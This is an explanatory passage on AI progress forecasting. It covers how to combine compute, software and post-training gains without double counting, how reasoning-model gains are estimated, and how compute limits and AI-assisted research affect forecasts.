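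The formula explains the first result. Growth of 4.2x a year is 0.62 OOM, and multiplying by r − 1 = 0.33 gives 0.20 OOM, or about 1.6x a year. All of this "software progress" comes from compute. The models improve, and a developer still using LSTMs would fall further behind every year, but the 63% doesn't measure how fast anyone is inventing better algorithms. The rate measured against an old reference can be high even when there is no progress relative to current methods.

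It follows that a forecaster can't take yearly gains measured against different references and multiply them. Suppose she knows that the transformer's gain over the LSTM is about 1,290x at 10^22 FLOP, and that experts give a further 2x over a dense transformer. The product is 2,570x. However, a run with experts at 10^22 FLOP matches a dense run at 2 × 10^22, and each OOM of transformer compute is worth 1.33 OOMs of LSTM compute. The 2x is therefore worth 0.30 × 1.33 = 0.40 OOM in LSTM units, or 2.5x, and the correct total is about 3,230x. To chain two gains properly, she has to work through the reference algorithms one at a time:

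log E = log k₁ + r₁ × (log k₂ + r₂ × log C)

Here k₁ and r₁ compare the oldest method with the middle one, and k₂ and r₂ compare the middle one with the newest. Multiplying separate gains is right only if r₁ is 1.

Multiplication gave too low a total in that example, but it can also give one that is far too high. A commenter on an online forum illustrates this with a farm that grows ten times more apples one year, ten times more oranges the next and ten times more pears the year after. Multiplying the three gains suggests a thousandfold increase (3 OOMs), but the total harvest is only ten times larger (1 OOM). Software gains could behave the same way if each year's improvement helps only with the models and benchmarks of its time. For example, a trick for getting more out of scarce data in small models may do nothing for the much larger models that come later.

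The analogy is less convincing for the biggest improvements. Another commenter replied that these gains do accumulate, because transformers still beat LSTMs at larger scales and the better split of compute still helps. That seems right, and the first commenter accepts that some gains compound. But he points to a direct comparison on the same data, in which changes to dense transformers added up to about 5x over six years, or 0.12 OOM a year. This is far below the usual trend estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 OOM a year, though it leaves out mixture-of-experts and better data. Comparing the complete old and new systems at the compute level in the forecast avoids having to determine which yearly gains survive.

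### The running example with a steeper line

Suppose the forecaster took her software trend of 0.5 OOM a year from historical data in which LSTM-era methods are the reference, and that r = 1.33 describes the growth of the gain. Her compute term is +2.0 OOMs, which raises the software multiplier by 2.0 × 0.33 = 0.66 OOM without any new software. New algorithms and data then have to supply only the other 1.34. She can write her software term as

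software = 1.34 + 0.33 × growth in compute

The total is still 5.0 only if compute grows by 2.0 OOMs, as it did over the period her trend is based on. The table keeps post-training at 1.0 OOM and the supply of new algorithms unchanged, and adds the milder r of 1.10 from the work on experts.

| Growth in compute | Plain sum | Total if r = 1.10 | Total if r = 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 OOMs | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
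| 2.0 OOMs | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 OOM | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| None | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

If compute doesn't grow, the plain sum gives 1,000x and the corrected sum about 220x. Forethought makes a similar comparison for the past, using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. The gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400x along the actual path of compute but 155x for runs held at 10^18 FLOP, so holding compute fixed halves the pace from 0.54 to 0.27 OOM a year. Nearly all of the 155x came from the transformer, so the pace since then would be much slower still. Forethought adds that the future could differ in either direction, because larger runs may justify new kinds of improvement that had no counterpart at smaller scales.

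The correction with r = 1.33 doesn't suit every software estimate. The Rosetta Stone paper measures software progress in units of compute for dense transformers like Meta's LLaMA models, so its rate excludes transformers' growing advantage over LSTMs. A forecaster using that estimate should look for improvements whose gains have grown relative to dense transformers. For one of these, mixture-of-experts, the evidence suggests an r of about 1.1, but there is no good estimate of r for software as a whole.

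The choice of reference also changes what the total means. The forecaster said her software term was a saving relative to today's methods. If her trend is actually in LSTM units, compute and software together add 4.0 OOMs in those units, but only 3.0 OOMs in units of today's transformer, after dividing by 1.33. Excluding post-training gains, a developer with today's software would then need 10^29 FLOP to match the new model, not the 10^30 she claimed. Her capability forecast can still be right if she compares the 4.0 OOMs with past progress measured against the same LSTM reference.

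## Adding post-training gains without counting them twice

The last entry in the running example is 1.0 OOM for post-training, which covers reinforcement learning, tools, longer reasoning and anything else developers add after pretraining. It is the entry most likely to overlap with the others, because published figures for compute and software often already include some post-training. It is also the hardest to measure, because some gains take little training compute. Giving a model a web browser takes almost none, so a forecaster can only express the benefit in FLOP by estimating how much extra training compute would improve the model by the same amount.

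### From a benchmark score to OOMs

The gain is C'/C, where C is the training compute of the enhanced model and C' is the training compute a plain model would need for the same score. Davidson and colleagues specify that the plain models should be trained with a good split of compute between model size and data. Otherwise the ratio partly reflects how inefficiently the plain models were trained.

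They relied on published results and ran no new experiments. The simplest evidence is a small enhanced model that beats a large plain one. On a set of mathematical word problems, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a verifier, a second model that picks the best of 100 attempted solutions, beat a 175-billion-parameter version without one. The larger model took about 26 times the training compute, so the gain is at least 26x, or 1.4 OOMs. Training the verifier added only about 0.05% to the training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

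When no such pair exists, they fit a line. A better way of training verifiers raised one mathematics score by 8 points, and 200 times the pretraining compute raised it by 20. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to 8/20 of log10(200), which is 0.92 OOM, or about 8x the pretraining compute.

The estimated gain from a post-training enhancement depends heavily on how much models without it improve with compute. When Davidson and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models, asking a model to reason step by step seemed to be worth at least a 9x increase in compute (0.95 OOM) on several benchmarks. But the largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size, so scaling up helped less than it should have, which made the enhancement look better by comparison. With newer models that probably didn't have this problem, they got 1.2x to 2x (0.1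 to 0.3 OOM) on seven of eight benchmarks. Some of the drop is due to the choice of tasks, since the newer tests involved less mathematics.

Gains also vary by task within a single system. Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, gained more than 20x on factual and mathematical questions and more than 7x on general question answering. It had no significant gain in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Researchers also tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does well. These figures date from 2023, and many of the techniques are now standard, so the survey's method is now more useful than its numbers.

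### What happens when developers combine enhancements

The largest gains in the survey came from combinations, but Davidson and colleagues put little confidence in that pattern. They suspect that several enhancements aimed at the same task together yield much less than the product of their separate gains. Multiplying five gains of 10x each, for example, would give 100,000x, as much as the whole forecast in the running example. Too few studies reported both separate and combined results for them to test that suspicion.

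Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on scientific papers, shows how little a single figure can mean. The researchers also tried majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and submits its most common answer. These are the gains that Davidson and colleagues got from fitted lines, with the contribution of voting worked out by division:

| Benchmark | Extra training alone | With voting added | Implied gain from voting |
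|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700x | 1,200,000x | about 700x (2.8 OOMs) |
| OCWCourses (university science) | 67x | 2,400x | 36x (1.6 OOMs) |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple choice) | 5x | 12x | 2.4x (0.4 OOM) |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 5x | 6x | 1.2x (0.1 OOM) |

They call some of these figures implausibly high and attribute them to the straight-line fit. Even without the top row, the gain from the same voting procedure ranges from 0.1 to 1.6 OOMs, so a forecaster can't add the gain from voting on one benchmark to the gain from a tool on another.

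AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, was measured in a better way. Its developers added six enhancements one after another to a billion-parameter model, and its solve rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six steps lowered the score slightly. Each enhancement was added to a system that already included the earlier ones, so the final score reflects all their interactions and there is no need to multiply separate gains. With all six enhancements, a 300-million-parameter model beat the billion-parameter model without them, which took about six times the compute. The combined gain was therefore at least 0.8 OOM.

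Later work hasn't supplied the missing evidence. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* also concludes that the existing data are insufficient, and lists how well enhancements combine among the most important questions to test experimentally.

### The value of reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem at length before answering. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by roughly 10, with a range from 1x to 100x.

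Epoch AI applied the same logic as the 2023 survey, with a better curve. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute. It then used the curve to estimate the compute needed to match o1's score, and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely base. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9x. The same kind of comparison between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave broadly similar results.

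The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Developers improved their pretraining methods over the years that the GPT curve covers, and the fit attributes the resulting gains to compute. This makes the curve too steep and the estimated gain too small. If better methods had contributed half of the rise in scores, the fitted slope would be twice the true one, and on the straight part of the curve an apparent 10x gain would be 100x. The Claude comparison could overstate the gain, because it assumes that the newer model differs from the older one only in its reasoning training. If Anthropic made other improvements, some of the gain came from those.

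The gain was also uneven across tasks. For one setting of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was four times as large on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond, a difference of 0.6 OOM. Reasoning models beat their counterparts on about 90% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, but they were barely better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. One likely reason is that developers can check mathematical answers automatically, which makes it easy to train on them. Most benchmarks have checkable answers, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates the gain on ordinary work. Our forecaster should say which tasks her 1.0 OOM refers to.

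### Four double counts to check

**Post-training inside the software term.** Researchers who estimate software progress from the scores of finished models are measuring post-training along with everything else. To find out, she should check whether the scores come from released models or from models straight out of pretraining. The amount to drop depends on the source:

| Source of the software term | Post-training already in it | What to add |
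|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | None | The full post-training term |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Some | Only the gains that the data miss |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Some | Only the gains that the data miss |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All, by intention | Nothing |

If she adopts Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year, software and post-training together add 4.0 OOMs over four years. With 2.0 for compute, her total is 6.0. Adding her own 1.0 for post-training would count those gains twice and raise the total to 7.0.

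The middle rows are harder to correct. Suppose a sample covers two years, and only the newer models in it had reasoning training. A single jump of 10x would contribute 0.5 OOM a year to the measured trend. Extending that trend for four years would add 2.0 OOMs, which amounts to predicting two more jumps of the same size. She may expect those jumps, but she shouldn't add them again as post-training gains.

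**Reinforcement-learning compute inside the compute term.** Suppose a developer spends 10^26 FLOP on pretraining and another 10^26 on reinforcement learning, and the finished model matches a plain one pretrained with 10^27. There are two correct ways to write this in OOMs:

- Count pretraining only: 26.0 + 1.0 = 27.0
- Count all training compute: 26.3 + 0.7 = 27.0

Adding 26.3 from one source to 1.0 from another, for a total of 27.3, counts the reinforcement-learning compute twice. This error may be present whenever the compute figure covers all of training but the post-training gain is measured against pretraining alone. Dropping the reinforcement-learning compute from the compute term, or restating the gain against total compute, corrects it.

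This hardly mattered for the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI thinks took less than 20% more compute than their counterparts, an error of less than 0.08 OOM. But the share can grow quickly. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, four months after o1's release. A September 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Such a choice moves progress from the compute term to the post-training term. Adding a compute trend from before the shift to a post-training trend from after it would overstate the total.

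A model can score higher with no further training if it uses more compute when answering, either by thinking for longer or by attempting a question many times. For AlphaCode, increasing the number of attempted solutions from a thousand to a million improved results as much as increasing training compute by more than 100x. The user has to supply this extra compute again for every problem. A gain is of this kind if it changes with the number of attempts or the length of the reasoning.

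About half of the 10x for reasoning models seems to be of this kind. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and found that reasoning training and thinking time contributed roughly equally. If the split is equal in OOMs, each is worth about 0.5. The training half also adds to running costs, because even with extended thinking off, the new model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the old one. Turning it on multiplied the token count by another 10 to 20.

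For a forecast at a fixed cost per answer, she should drop the half due to thinking time. If she wants to know what the best system can do at any price, she can keep that half as a separate line with the running cost beside it. In either case she has to treat today's model and the future one alike, because giving only the future model a large thinking budget would credit it with a gain that today's model could also have.

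The 10x for reasoning models is a gain over models without reasoning training. If she copied her 1.0 OOM from that estimate, it doesn't belong in a forecast that starts from a current reasoning model, which already has that gain. Only further gains count. She can catch this mistake by checking whether the gain is measured against a system older than the forecast's starting point.

There is almost no evidence on how quickly such further gains arrive. Epoch AI says developers publish too little about post-training compute to establish a reliable trend. The main figure it knows of is 3x a year, from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it. Over four years that would be 1.9 OOMs, nearly twice the 1.0 in the running example, which she should label as a guess.

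### When the gain has no value

The method fails if no amount of pretraining would bring a plain model to the new score. Many agent systems let a model run code, store notes and browse the web. A plain model that can only produce text can't do the same tasks at any size, so C' doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues left out several agent systems for this reason.

A ceiling has the same effect. Suppose plain models follow an S-shaped curve that levels off at 70%, and the current one scores 35%. An enhancement that raises the score to 60% might be worth 0.8 OOM on that curve. Reaching 69% would be worth 1.8 OOMs and 69.9% about 2.8, but no amount of compute would get a plain model to 71%, so that score has no compute equivalent. Near the ceiling, a gain of 0.9 points adds a whole OOM and could easily be noise. A very large estimate may therefore mean only that more compute had stopped raising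 the score.

The plain models sometimes get worse with scale. In the newer data on step-by-step reasoning, the eighth benchmark gave a "gain" of 0.05x because the model with 175 billion parameters scored lower than the one with 52 billion. Yet the reasoning prompt raised the larger model's score by more than ten points. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* finds such reversals fairly often among pretrained models, whereas the best post-trained score at each level of compute rises much more steadily. Where the plain curve goes up and down, one score can correspond to several values of C', or to none.

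A post-training gain can also be equivalent to a pretraining run that developers couldn't carry out. Epoch AI notes that they don't have enough text for a run many OOMs larger than today's, and that filling the gap with synthetic text would probably change the scaling curve. An estimate of 10,000x then relies on extrapolating the current curve further than any real model could follow it.

The safest entry in these cases is a lower bound from the largest plain model tested. If a plain model with 30 times the compute still falls short, the gain on that task is more than 1.5 OOMs, but the data don't show how much more. For tasks that plain models can't attempt, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent system with another. The result is then measured against an early agent, so it can't go into a sum of gains measured against plain models. The forecaster would have to describe the new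 ability in words and leave it out of the total.

### Whether the gains grow with the base model

If post-training helps large models more than small ones, part of the post-training term depends on growth in compute, just as part of the software term does. One good reason to expect larger gains in large models is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for its successes, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Forethought also points to several studies in which small models levelled off much lower than large ones when trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2.

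These observations suggest that a model must reach a minimum size before a technique works. A technique that fails on GPT-2 could still give a constant gain above some larger scale. The forecast would be affected only if the gain grew between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP, the range it covers. In the newer data on step-by-step reasoning, the benefit didn't noticeably increase between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters on seven of the eight benchmarks.

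*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes the most controlled test so far. The researchers pretrained models of 10 sizes with 11 compute budgets, from 6.5 × 10^16 to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, and then fine-tuned them on puzzles whose answers are sequences of moves. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining were consistently better after fine-tuning too. This doesn't show that the gain from fine-tuning grows with scale, because the better base model would still be better after fine-tuning if fine-tuning were worth exactly 1 OOM at every scale.

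Another of its results, which depends on the kind of fine-tuning, bears more directly on the question. Training on answers alone improved the models' first attempts at every scale. But when the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts was right, the benefit shrank as the models grew. The larger models scored higher on that measure when trained instead on worked reasoning followed by the answer, especially on hard puzzles. These results come from one type of puzzle and from runs at least six OOMs smaller than today's largest run in the running example.

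Forethought thinks it likely that the gains from reinforcement learning depend strongly on scale, but says nobody has a formula that links training compute to the size of the gain. An experiment to find one would be hard to design because reinforcement learning follows a long series of choices about data and training, any of which could affect the result. Its main benefit may also be on tasks unlike those in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that benefit. Until better evidence appears, it is reasonable to assume a constant gain in the central estimate and to include a variant in which the gain grows with compute. If it grew by 0.2 OOM for every OOM of compute, 0.4 of her 1.0 OOM could come from larger base models, and she would lose that 0.4 if compute stopped growing.

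### The dispute over "unhobbling"

These difficulties underlie a dispute over Aschenbrenner's forecast, which uses "unhobbling" for roughly what this section calls post-training. A critic on an online forum objected that his OOMs have no clear unit. The term seemed to refer to compute, algorithmic improvements and capability, and one of his charts had no indication of which it showed. The critic accepted that step-by-step reasoning and similar techniques improve models, but saw no basis for measuring the improvement in powers of ten.

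A commenter replied that the essay does define the unit. Compute is measured in FLOP, better algorithms by the training FLOP they save, and unhobbling by the increase in training compute that would have brought the same improvement. The commenter granted that this last quantity is vague and hard to measure, but said that didn't make it unreal. The critic answered that the total can't be measured if one of its parts can't be.

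The reply is right about the definition, which is the one Davidson and colleagues use, but for agents there is often no value that satisfies it. The critic's last point applies to anyone who adds unhobbling to the total. It has less force against Aschenbrenner's total, because he left unhobbling out.

Adding it also distorts the comparison with the past, because Aschenbrenner's figure for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 leaves out unhobbling too. People's impression of GPT-4 came largely from a product that already had post-training. If a forecaster adds 1.0 OOM of post-training to the future jump, she should also add the post-training gain between GPT-2 and GPT-4 to the past one. Otherwise the future jump will look larger only because it includes more kinds of gain.

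### Cutting a total by judgement

Some forecasters suspect double counting but can't say where it is, so they lower the total. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates how far AI software could improve before reaching its limits. It lists possible gains in learning efficiency over the human brain and gives their sum as 4 to 12 OOMs, then lowers the top of the range to 10 because 12 seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap.

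A reader then added up the upper figures and got 14 (5 + 1 + 2.5 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 + 1). One of the researchers agreed that the 12 was a mistake and corrected it, but kept the final figure at 10 for the time being. The allowance for overlap and implausibility therefore doubled from 2 OOMs to 4, although nobody had found any new overlap. This suggests that the 10 came from a sense of what total was believable rather than an estimate of how much the items overlapped.

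Such a judgement can still be better than no correction if readers can see how large the correction is. Here they could, and the researcher also reran the model with an upper limit of 16 OOMs to test how much the results depended on the judgement. In under a year, the chance of more than three years' progress barely changed, but the chance of more than ten years' progress rose from around 15% to around 25%. A forecaster who makes such a cut should publish the total before and after it and name the pairs of items she thinks overlap.

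## Forecasting when one driver depends on another

Even if gains from compute, software and post-training multiply exactly, forecasts of them may not be independent, because developers also use compute to run the experiments that improve software. A forecaster who expects past trends to continue can mostly ignore this dependence, because her software trend already reflects the experiments that developers ran. But if she wants to estimate what would happen with less compute, she has to account for the effect on software progress too.

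### A model of research that runs on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a simple version of the link. They forecast the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. They assume that the horizon Y depends on software and training compute only through their product:

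Y = F(A × C)

This is separability again, except that A now covers every software gain. A second equation, borrowed from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research, describes how A changes:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experiment compute, which developers use for research rather than for training the final model. The exponent λ sets how strongly the pace of research depends on E at a given moment. Doubling E doubles the pace if λ is 1 and raises it by about 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

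Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, g_A:

g_A ∝ A^(−β) × E^λ

Better software pulls this rate down and more experiments push it up. When growth is steady, the two effects cancel. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

0 = −β × g_A + λ × g_E, so g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Software therefore grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If experiment compute stops growing, software still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

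If training and experiment compute both grow at rate g, effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β) × g. Halving g halves this whole rate, including the part that comes from software. The time horizon's growth rate also halves if F is a power law.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the time before them falls in the period of slower growth. In a variant where the benefit of extra compute shrinks with scale, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

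The evidence supports the first equation better than the second. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope explains 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark. But the algorithms are the same throughout a family, so this comparison can't show whether software progress would slow if compute growth slowed. The historical trend can't show this either, because compute and the horizon both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025.

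The model also treats experiment compute as the only input to research, so research labour cannot be a bottleneck and a rapid software takeoff on fixed compute is ruled out. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers in an appendix, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They give labour a weight of 0.67 in research effort, but the study they cite gives that weight to compute. Correcting this would bring the fall closer to 50%, so their conclusion still holds.

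### Halving compute growth in the running example

The compute and software terms in the running example are each 2.0 OOMs over four years. If experiment compute has been growing as fast as training compute, λ/β is 1. Now suppose growth in both kinds of compute halves.

A forecaster who ignores the dependence subtracts 1.0 from the compute term alone and gets a total of 4.0. If software growth also halves at once, the total falls by another 1.0 to 3.0. The answer lies between these because software responds with a lag. On the first day of the slowdown, developers have as much experiment compute as they would have had anyway, and research slows only as their compute falls behind the old path.

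The second equation can be solved for the size of the lag. Let G be the new growth in experiment compute over the four years, in OOMs, and let m be the old growth rate divided by the new one. Then

software gain = (1/β) × log10(1 + m × (10^(λG) − 1))

With G = 1, m = 2 and both exponents equal to 1, the gain is log10(19), or 1.28 OOMs. The total is 1.0 + 1.28 + 1.0 = 3.28. With both exponents at 0.5, software adds 1.45 and the total is 3.45. The same method covers a complete freeze in compute:

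| Compute growth over four years | Plain sum | Software adjusts at once | With lag, λ = β = 1 | With lag, λ = β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 OOMs | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 OOM | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| None | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Whitfill and colleagues ignore the lag because, when compute grows as fast as it has, software closes half the gap to its new growth rate within months. Compute grows more slowly in the example, so the lag is longer. With λ = 1, closing half the gap takes about 7 months at the old growth rate but 14 months once growth has halved, and with λ = 0.5 it takes more than two years. In a four-year forecast, the lag makes a difference of 0.3 to 0.5 OOM. Any part of the software gain that grows mechanically with scale would shrink immediately, bringing the total closer to 3.0.

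These totals keep post-training at 1.0, which is generous because post-training research also needs experiments. In the original model, A includes post-training, so halving compute growth would eventually halve the whole forecast, from 5.0 to 2.5.

She also has to specify which compute slows down. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. If a developer let its largest run grow more slowly but kept expanding its experiments, 4.0 would be about right. A chip shortage would probably affect both.

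### How much compute research needs

The second equation assumes that researchers need ever more compute to keep software improving at the same rate. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* looks for direct evidence in 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Its author, Peter Barnett, added up the compute used for experiments in the publications that introduced them.

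Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, experiment compute grew 2.53x a year, or 0.40 OOM. The computing power of the hardware used grew 2.14x a year. Chip performance per dollar improved by only about 1.3x a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP.

But rising compute use doesn't prove that innovations need more compute, since researchers with more chips may just run larger experiments. Capping experiments at the compute used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations, and so would capping them at eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no training compute because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently. Some of these, such as methods for dividing a model across many chips, still needed a lot of hardware for testing.

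Half of the innovations don't necessarily account for half of the progress, because the count gives a minor change the same weight as the transformer. The original transformer experiments used only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. This seems to conflict with Josephson's argument that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But the original publication doesn't include the later work that showed how well transformers scale, so the experiments are easier to reconcile with Josephson's argument if discovery takes little compute and validation takes a lot.

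Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments, which could account for most of the compute used in research. They are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used. Researchers might have needed less than the figures show, because with less compute they might have been more careful. The study can't show how a cap on compute would affect innovation, because nobody has imposed one.

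### Whether labour can replace experiments

More or better researchers could partly make up for scarce compute by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping bad ones early and learning more from small models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labour when the price of labour relative to compute rises by 1%. A value above 1 means the two are good substitutes, and a value near zero means adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

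Their first model measures research compute in FLOP and gives an elasticity of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The second model counts the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

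Neither estimate settles the question. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. The second model requires data on how the number of frontier-sized experiments changed, but this assumption makes that number constant. The estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 also implies a very different ratio, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of training compute.

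Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that software progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford runs near the frontier. Josephson replies that "small" now means experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which would have been a vast amount of compute a few years ago. Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

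Extrapolating from small experiments helps less than it seems to if those experiments must keep growing with frontier models. Suppose a laboratory can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth the size of its largest model. It can then run a thousand times more of them than it could at full size, but when its largest model grows tenfold, each experiment must grow tenfold too. To escape the bottleneck, researchers would have to get steadily better at extrapolating.

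If compute growth halves in the running example, strong substitution would move the answer towards 4.0, as long as developers could add enough researchers. Weak substitution would leave it between 3.0 and 3.5. The evidence on substitution is too thin to justify a narrower range, and choosing one of the two models would largely determine the forecast.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the effects of scarcity

Scarcity may also have the opposite effect and push developers towards efficiency. The usual example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained under American export controls. Its training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Llama 3.1-405B, which Sanderson and colleagues describe as comparable or worse, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100. DeepSeek used mixture-of-experts layers, lower-precision arithmetic and a form of attention that saves memory.

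The comparison shows that a developer with limited compute can make large software gains, but not that the limits caused them, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have done with more chips. Its chief executive said that money had never been the problem and that bans on advanced chips were. Some observers doubt the reported training figures. Even if the figures are right, chip-hours for training don't measure how much compute DeepSeek used for experiments.

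DeepSeek could also use ideas that others had found with their own compute. Of the 17 innovations that *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists for DeepSeek-V3, only five came from DeepSeek itself, and even that share is probably too high because developers tend to cite their own work. A company that faces a compute shortage alone can keep borrowing from the rest of the field, but there would be fewer new ideas to borrow if every developer faced the same shortage. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore better evidence about export controls on one country than about a worldwide slowdown.

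A forecaster could allow for this effect by adding something back to the software term. In the halved-growth case, an extra 0.3 OOM from work redirected towards efficiency would raise 3.3 to 3.6. There is no good estimate of its size, so the effect belongs in a variant of the forecast.

### Progress that pays for more compute

Better models can also raise revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues describe two feedback loops driven by that revenue. In the first, it pays for more training compute, which produces still better models. This loop could run even if software never improved. In the second, the revenue pays for experiments that improve the software.

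Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that more efficient software leads companies to spend more on compute, because a more intelligent system is so valuable that they put the savings into training smarter models. If he is right, an increase in the software term should raise the compute term as well.

Compute growth can also depend on software progress. Revenue at the leading laboratories has grown about 3x a year, but outside investors finance most of their spending, so the compute term depends partly on what those investors expect. If software progress falls 1.0 OOM short of the forecast and disappointed investors then cut compute growth by 0.3 OOM, the total falls short by at least 1.3 OOM.

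Expansion can also provoke opposition. In the first three months of 2026, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States. These effects have probably been positive on balance so far, since both spending and capability have grown quickly, but past growth is a poor guide to how investors or voters would react to a shock.

### AI that speeds up research

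AI systems that help with research link all the terms in the sum. More compute, better software or better post-training makes a more capable model, which may then make software improve faster. If this feedback loop is strong enough, progress speeds up even with no growth in compute or staff.

To sustain faster growth, each round of software progress has to raise research effort by enough to produce a larger next round. A one-off improvement in research speeds up growth only temporarily. In the running example with λ = β = 1, doubling research effort from the first day and keeping it at twice its old path adds about 0.3 OOM to software over four years. The growth rate jumps, then falls back towards its old value as ideas get harder to find.

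Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 whether this is happening. They assumed that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so in the long run a given percentage increase in effort brings an equal percentage increase in software efficiency. They estimated that capability rises by about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index when the natural logarithm of software efficiency rises by 1. For the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain on the index must therefore raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

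Cunningham and colleagues compared this with reports from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when evidence of any benefit to engineers was inconclusive. Staff surveyed in 2026 reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, this gain is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

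This conclusion depends heavily on the software term. If software improves by 10x a year, Anson Ho's personal best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the reported 9%. But a METR survey of technical workers found smaller self-reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, and even 2x is only about 4% per point. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now, which would raise the threshold. "Probably not yet" is a fair reading of the evidence, but the margin is uncertain.

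Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two conditions that this calculation combines. AI has to take over new research tasks quickly enough, and it has to need less compute for the tasks it can already do. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks humans still do limit research progress, and if it only takes over new tasks, developers have to spread a fixed amount of compute over more and more tasks. The returns for both must exceed 1, and the central estimates are 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency.

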